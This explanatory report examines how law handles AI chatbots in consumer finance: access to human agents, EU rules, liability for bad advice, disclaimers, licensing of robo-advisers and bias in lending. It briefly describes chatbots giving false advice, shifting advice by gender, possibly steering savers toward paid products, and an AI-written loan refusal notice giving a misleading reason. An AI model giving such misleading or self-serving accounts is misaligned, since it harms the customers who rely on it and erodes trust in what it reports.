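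Bieker, Kim and Groh (2025), in *Regulatory Rollback And Lingering Limbo*, report that the CFPB dropped cases, ended obligations under earlier settlements and announced in November 2025 that it expected to run out of money in 2026. State attorneys general can still sue under the federal act, and the banking regulators share responsibility for banks. A customer stuck in a doom loop today has much the same rights as in 2023, but a federal agency is less likely to enforce them.

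### Who pays for the person on the phone?

Human service is expensive. If a bank answers every call free of charge, the cost ends up in customers' fees and interest rates, including those of customers who never call. A chatbot costs less per conversation, works at any hour and can handle thousands of conversations at once, which matters when an app fails and everybody asks the same question. One expert in The Independent's article thinks it is reasonable to charge for a human adviser when the customer gets something of real value. Terwiesch similarly says that people tend to propose a human in the loop without noticing that "that is when it gets expensive".

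The shared cost matters more when more people call. Suppose a bank has a million customers, 5% of them need a person once a year, and each call costs the bank $10. Free calls then cost $500,000, or 50 cents per customer, which is cheap insurance against a problem most people don't expect to have. If every customer calls four times a year instead, the cost is $40 per customer, and those who are happy with the app can fairly object to sharing it.

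So the cost argument is a good reason to have customers try a chatbot first, but a much weaker reason to keep them from reaching staff. Easy access to staff may even encourage customers to use the chatbot. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* finds that customers use chatbots less than they should, and suggests, as one remedy, quicker access to a live agent when the chatbot fails. People are presumably more willing to try a chatbot if they won't lose much time when it fails.

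Charging customers to reach a person also creates a bad incentive, because the bank earns more when its chatbot fails. James Heimers of the marketing agency Rapp, also in The Independent, warns against making the fee "a ransom to escape a broken system". A bank could avoid this incentive by refunding the fee whenever it made the mistake. Packin asks for access that is affordable, not necessarily free, so a small refundable fee might satisfy her.

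Another common defence is that a chatbot is "better than nothing". Grose (2024), in *Human Interaction Is Now a Luxury Good*, often hears it about education and therapy, where many people would otherwise get no help. It applies to banking at night, but it is weaker during the day because the chatbot usually replaced a call centre.

### The European right to reach a human

European law has gone further than American law here. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial services sold at a distance, which in practice mostly means online. A consumer using a firm's online tools, such as a chatbot or a robo-adviser, can request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract, but afterwards only "in justified cases". Member states have had to apply these rules since 19 June 2026. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that the EU's consumer credit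 rules contain a similar guarantee.

The right is limited to particular sectors. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* reported in June 2025 that EU consumers had no general right to insist on a human, and that it was unclear if the European Commission would propose one. For example, EU consumers can demand a person when buying travel insurance online, but may not be able to when an airline cancels their flight.

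The directive also gives its strongest protection before the sale, when the problem Packin describes is smallest. At that stage a bank wants the customer's business and already has good reason to provide an employee to talk to. The people in the CFPB's complaints already had an account, or a debt collector pursuing them, and the firm had little to gain from talking to them. If courts and regulators accept a frozen account or a disputed payment as a justified case, European bank customers have most of what Packin is asking for. If they read the term narrowly, the right will mainly help customers before the sale.

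## Who answers when generative AI gives bad advice or helps refuse a loan?

Once a customer has acted on a chatbot's bad advice, it is too late for an employee to correct it, and someone has to bear the loss. Packin has written about responsibility for AI in general, but she does not appear to have applied her argument to chatbots that give financial advice, or to have discussed the subject in a later *Forbes* column or in comments to the press.

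### What Packin has said about responsibility

The public conversation about ChatGPT at Baruch took place on 16 March 2023, according to the Zicklin School of Business's *Chatting with the Future* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4 two days earlier. Both professors said that the law is only the minimum standard of behaviour and that people must consider their ethical obligations where regulation is missing, according to *Baruch College's Ethics Week* (2023) in the student newspaper, The Ticker. In joint answers to Baruch College afterwards, they called AI "mostly a neutral tool" and said that what matters is how people use it.

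Eight months earlier, Freiman and Geslevich Packin (2022) had argued in *AI Products Cannot be Moral Agents* that responsibility lies with the companies behind the technology. Their article appeared in Hebrew in July 2022 and in the *Toronto Star* that August, before ChatGPT existed. University of Haifa's *AI products cannot be moral agents* quotes their main point, that debates about whether an algorithm is sentient or has legal rights distract people from who should be liable and help companies blame the AI for harm. The philosopher Wasserziehr similarly argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that humanising AI makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. Giving a bank's chatbot a first name, as Bank of America did with Erica, makes it a little easier to blame the chatbot for a mistake.

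This argument rules out blaming the software, but it leaves open whether the bank that uses the model or the company that built it should be held responsible. In consumer finance, these are often different companies. If AI is a neutral tool, most of the responsibility would fall on the bank. The subtitle of the *Toronto Star* article holds the tech industry responsible for "what it develops", which points to the developer.

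In *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us*, Packin and Jabotinsky (2024) discuss how governments react to technologies they don't yet know how to regulate. Italy, for example, banned ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023. A ban prohibits an activity, while a blacklist names particular firms, people or countries, damaging their reputation and making it harder for them to borrow. Packin and Jabotinsky want regulators to publish clear rules before punishing anyone, and to be especially careful about blacklisting for conduct that officials consider unethical but that is legal. They would also penalise the executives responsible for illegal conduct, because a large firm may treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

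Packin added in the Zicklin School of Business's *High-Wire Act* (2025) that regulators should start with lighter measures and combine rewards with penalties. She also suggested "sandboxes", in which a company shows a regulator what it is developing and learns whether the regulator would accept it. These proposals cover technology in general, but the demand for clear rules applies especially to financial advice, since nobody has settled when a general-purpose chatbot's answer counts as regulated advice.

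### How accurate is the advice?

Packin made her clearest remark on accuracy in a webinar on 11 July 2023, which The Ticker reported. She said businesses would be reluctant to rely on ChatGPT, because "whether 80% of it is accurate or not, is less helpful" when a firm wants to guarantee its clients the best service. The 80% figure was illustrative. She gave the example of a New York lawyer who had got into trouble for relying on ChatGPT.

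The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed, counting only those it failed to answer correctly.

The rate applies only to the questions a model can't answer correctly. If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions and guesses on 60% of the other 20, it gives 12 wrong answers. At a rate of 5%, it would give one. That difference may matter more to a saver than a few extra correct answers, because a saver who gets "I don't know" knows to look elsewhere. The test isn't specific to finance.

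Tests on personal finance are fairly encouraging. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had 1,000 adults write their own requests for spending and investing advice, and gave the requests to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. They then simulated people who followed the advice from age 22 to 89. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, reports that the advice encouraged people to save while working, diversify and hold fewer shares after 45. The advice was worse after a shock, telling people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply even when they had savings.

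The simulation shows whether a lifetime of advice is sound overall, but it is less suited to catching one false statement about a tax rule. Schlosky and Raskie (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor*, looked for such mistakes by reviewing ChatGPT's answers to 21 invented cases. In one, a man with $500,000 of gambling debts wins a $750,000 jackpot. ChatGPT-4o ignored the tax on his winnings unless the researchers first told it to act as a very competent adviser. In another, a couple find $500,000 in cash and jewellery in the walls of their new home. ChatGPT assumed they could keep it, although the legal position is complicated. ChatGPT-5 gave similar advice but made fewer numerical mistakes. Newer models have since replaced both, so these errors may be gone.

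Experts can also disagree about what counts as an error. Schlosky and Raskie faulted ChatGPT for telling a man to pay off his $10,000 credit card debt before dealing with his emergency fund, insurance and budget. But he had $100,000 in the bank, so paying off the card first looks right. A court would have similar trouble judging advice that is debatable rather than false.

US law doesn't set a maximum error rate for financial chatbots. Caspi, Felber and Gillis explain in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation* that the SEC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, prohibit false, exaggerated or misleading statements to clients. *Agentic AI in Consumer Financial Services* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor's summary of a panel of lawyers, lists hallucinations and overconfidence in uncertain answers as risks under the laws against unfair and deceptive practices.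 A bank that picks a model with a high hallucination rate therefore takes a legal risk as well as risking its customers' money.

### One wrong answer, three kinds of company

Suppose a 52-year-old American asks a chatbot how to pay off a debt. It tells her to sell a bond fund in her individual retirement account (IRA) and withdraw $40,000, and says there is no penalty at her age. But withdrawals before age 59½ usually carry an additional 10% tax, so she owes $4,000 on top of any income tax.

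| Who runs the chatbot | Main duty to her | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Not to deceive her | CFPB, banking regulators, state attorneys general |
| Registered robo-adviser | To put her interests first and advise with care | SEC or a state regulator |
| General AI company | Not to deceive her, but no clear duty as an adviser | FTC, state attorneys general |

The bank is responsible for what its chatbot says, as it would be for an employee's statements. The false statement about the penalty mattered to the customer's decision, so this is close to a standard case of deception. If the bank's brokerage arm recommended the sale, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest would also bar it from putting its own interests ahead of hers.

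A registered robo-adviser owes its clients fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires advice that suits the client's objectives and needs, and advice that triggers a $4,000 tax without warning probably fails that test. The duty of loyalty becomes relevant if the firm stood to gain, for instance by getting her to move the money into a product that paid it more.

Even if a regulator takes action, she may not get her $4,000 back. Neither the federal ban on UDAAP nor the Investment Advisers Act gives customers a general right to sue for damages, so she would probably have to rely on state law or her contract.

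Her position is weakest against a general AI company. Caspi and colleagues go too far in writing that no clearly identifiable person or corporation can be held liable for such a tool's advice, because anyone can identify OpenAI or Google. But she would have difficulty showing that the company owed her an adviser's duty. US law excludes publishers from the Advisers Act if, among other things, their advice is impersonal, as in a newspaper column. An answer based on her age and her account isn't impersonal, so the company would struggle to qualify for that exclusion. Even then, it would be an investment adviser only if it were in the business of giving such advice for pay, and it is unclear whether a monthly subscription to a general chatbot counts.

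Human advisers who violate their duties can face regulatory penalties, civil liability and criminal charges. In PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI’s Ability to Offer Financial Advice*, Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, says the duty "has no teeth" without such consequences.

The FTC can act against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. *AI Consumer Protection and the Robot Lawyer* examines the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which marketed itself as the "world's first robot lawyer". A company that advertised a robot financial planner would run the same risk, but the FTC would find it harder to act against one that made no such claim. The FTC has also softened its approach. Olshan's *AI and Consumer Protection* reports that the agency set aside an earlier order against an AI company because it considered the order an undue burden on innovation.

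New York may go further with a bill, S7263, that would let people sue for their losses when a chatbot gives advice that only members of certain licensed professions may give, as Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains. The bill had passed a committee by April 2026, according to City & State New York (2026). Its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, told Fortune (2026) that it would also cover unlicensed financial advice. Whether it does will depend on the final list of professions, and much of the debate has been about doctors and lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects that the bill covers any "substantive response", which goes well beyond impersonating a professional.

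Under the bill, OpenAI would be responsible for ChatGPT because it runs the service. If a bank built its own chatbot on a licensed OpenAI model, the bank, not OpenAI, would be responsible. This rule fits Packin's description of AI as a neutral tool better than it fits the *Toronto Star* article's demand on developers.

### Does a disclaimer help?

Packin has called for robo-advisers to disclose possible bias, but she does not appear to have proposed a specific disclosure for financial advice from generative AI. Packin and Jabotinsky ask, but do not answer, whether news outlets should have to disclose their use of AI.

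An investment adviser must disclose all material facts, including conflicts of interest, while a general chatbot may simply add that its answer isn't financial advice. Caspi and colleagues doubt that such disclaimers are very effective, because the answers are personalised and persuasive and many users have nobody else to ask. In the IRA example, a disclaimer would not correct the false statement about the penalty. The New York bill would not let a company escape liability by telling users that the chatbot isn't human.

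The Israel Securities Authority looks at what a chatbot does instead of how the company labels it. It lets financial firms use chatbots to answer questions using analysts' reports, according to Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Israel Securities Authority Regulates Use of Chatbots on Financial Platforms*. The information must be the same for every user and match the full report, without filtering or emphasis that could amount to advice. The chatbot may only respond to questions, so it can't send a customer an unprompted alert about an investment. In 2024 the authority refused to let firms offer the chatbot without access to the full report. A firm may need a licence if customers get the impression that they are receiving personal advice.

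This line is fairly clear and close to the advance guidance Packin and Jabotinsky ask for. But it rules out most of what makes generative AI useful. A chatbot that follows these rules could tell the saver what an analyst wrote about her bond fund, but not whether she should sell it.

### Licensing the adviser

Schwarcz, Baker and Logue (2025), in *Regulating Robo-Advisors in an Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, would allow personal advice under stricter conditions. They argue that current US rules do too little to stop robo-advisers from persuading large numbers of people to buy costly and unsuitable products. Under their proposal, a robo-adviser would need a licence to use generative AI to match consumers with financial products. All robo-advisers, whether or not they use generative AI, would also owe heightened duties of care and loyalty, which courts or regulators could enforce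 after something went wrong.

Packin's second opinions and audits would require less of the provider than the duty of care or the licence. A second opinion might have saved the woman her $4,000, but only if she had thought to get one. An audit might show that the chatbot often gets retirement penalties wrong, but it wouldn't compensate anyone. The duty of care gives a harmed customer a basis for a claim, and the licence lets a regulator keep a bad system off the market. The proposals are compatible, and an audit could be part of the test for a licence.

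Caspi and colleagues argue that language models are so complex that it is almost impossible to prove whether one complies with existing rules. This is a bigger problem if the regulator has to explain how the model reaches its answers than if it only has to check them. A licensing authority could run a check roughly like the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues. It would have to repeat the check whenever the company updated the model, which would be expensive, and small companies might give up. The people who then lost access to cheap advice would often be those who can't afford a human adviser.

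The duty of loyalty addresses harm that an accuracy test could miss. Vereckey reports that Vanguard products appeared in 6% of the models' answers, though fewer than 0.4% of the prompts mentioned the company. Vanguard is known for low-cost funds, so this may be good advice. But a chatbot company that sold such mentions could steer millions of savers without making a false statement. Oren Bar-Gill, a law professor on the Consumer Finance Monitor panel, gave a similar warning about prices. If a customer thinks a product worth $50 is worth $120, an AI system that detects the mistake could charge $115.

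The licence would solve the problem of general chatbots only if the law treated them as robo-advisers. Otherwise, a company could avoid the licence and the duties by offering the same advice through a general-purpose product.

### Bias in credit decisions

A lender is responsible for a refusal even if its model helped make the decision, just as a bank is responsible for its chatbot's advice. It is harder to determine whether the refusal was unlawful. Packin and Lev-Aretz worked on discrimination by algorithms well before ChatGPT. The University of Haifa lists a 2018 book chapter, "Learning Algorithms and Discrimination", and an article then forthcoming in 2024, "Decentralized Credit Scoring: Black Box 3.0". This work concerns algorithms that assess and score people, not software that writes text.

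In their answers to Baruch College, the two said they were troubled by automated decisions in which error and bias systematically harm disadvantaged people, against a background of historical inequality. A scoring model can do this without anyone intending it. If a bank used to approve few borrowers from one district, its records contain few successful loans there, and a model trained on those records has little evidence that the residents repay. It therefore rejects most applicants from the district, and they can't build the repayment record that would correct the model.

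A claim of disparate impact was the natural legal response, because it didn't require proof that the bank meant to discriminate. But in November 2025, the CFPB proposed stating in Regulation B that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, doesn't allow such claims. It finalised its changes to the regulation in 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor, which lists disparate impact among the main topics for lenders, says the final rule fundamentally changes enforcement.

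If federal enforcement now requires intent, it no longer covers much of what worries Packin and Lev-Aretz. The model in the example isn't given an applicant's race, and nobody at the bank meant to exclude anyone. Refused applicants may still have claims under state law or, for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act. In March 2026, Bar-Gill expected lawsuits to focus increasingly on disparate impact, and more of them may now have to rely on those laws.

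The bias argument also applies to generative AI when a lender uses it for the same job, such as reading an applicant's bank statements and recommending a decision. Chatbots can also treat people differently in conversation. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, following the advice given to women left them with roughly $50,000 less at age 60. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in how men and women wrote their prompts. The remaining $17,000 or so arose because the models changed their advice when the researchers labelled the same prompt as a woman's. Choukhmane points out that some of this may reflect reasonable assumptions about women's circumstances. But users can't tell unless the chatbot states those assumptions.

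That test was about saving and investing, which the lending law doesn't cover. If a lender's chatbot gave women less encouraging answers about a loan, some might never apply, and no refusal would appear in the lender's records. Regulation B restricts statements that discourage applicants on grounds such as sex or race, but the CFPB's 2026 rule changed that restriction too.

Generative AI could also make refusals harder to challenge. A lender might use it to write the notice that explains a refusal. The notice could give a plausible reason, such as too much existing debt, when the scoring model had relied mainly on something else. The applicant might then spend a year paying off debt and be refused again.
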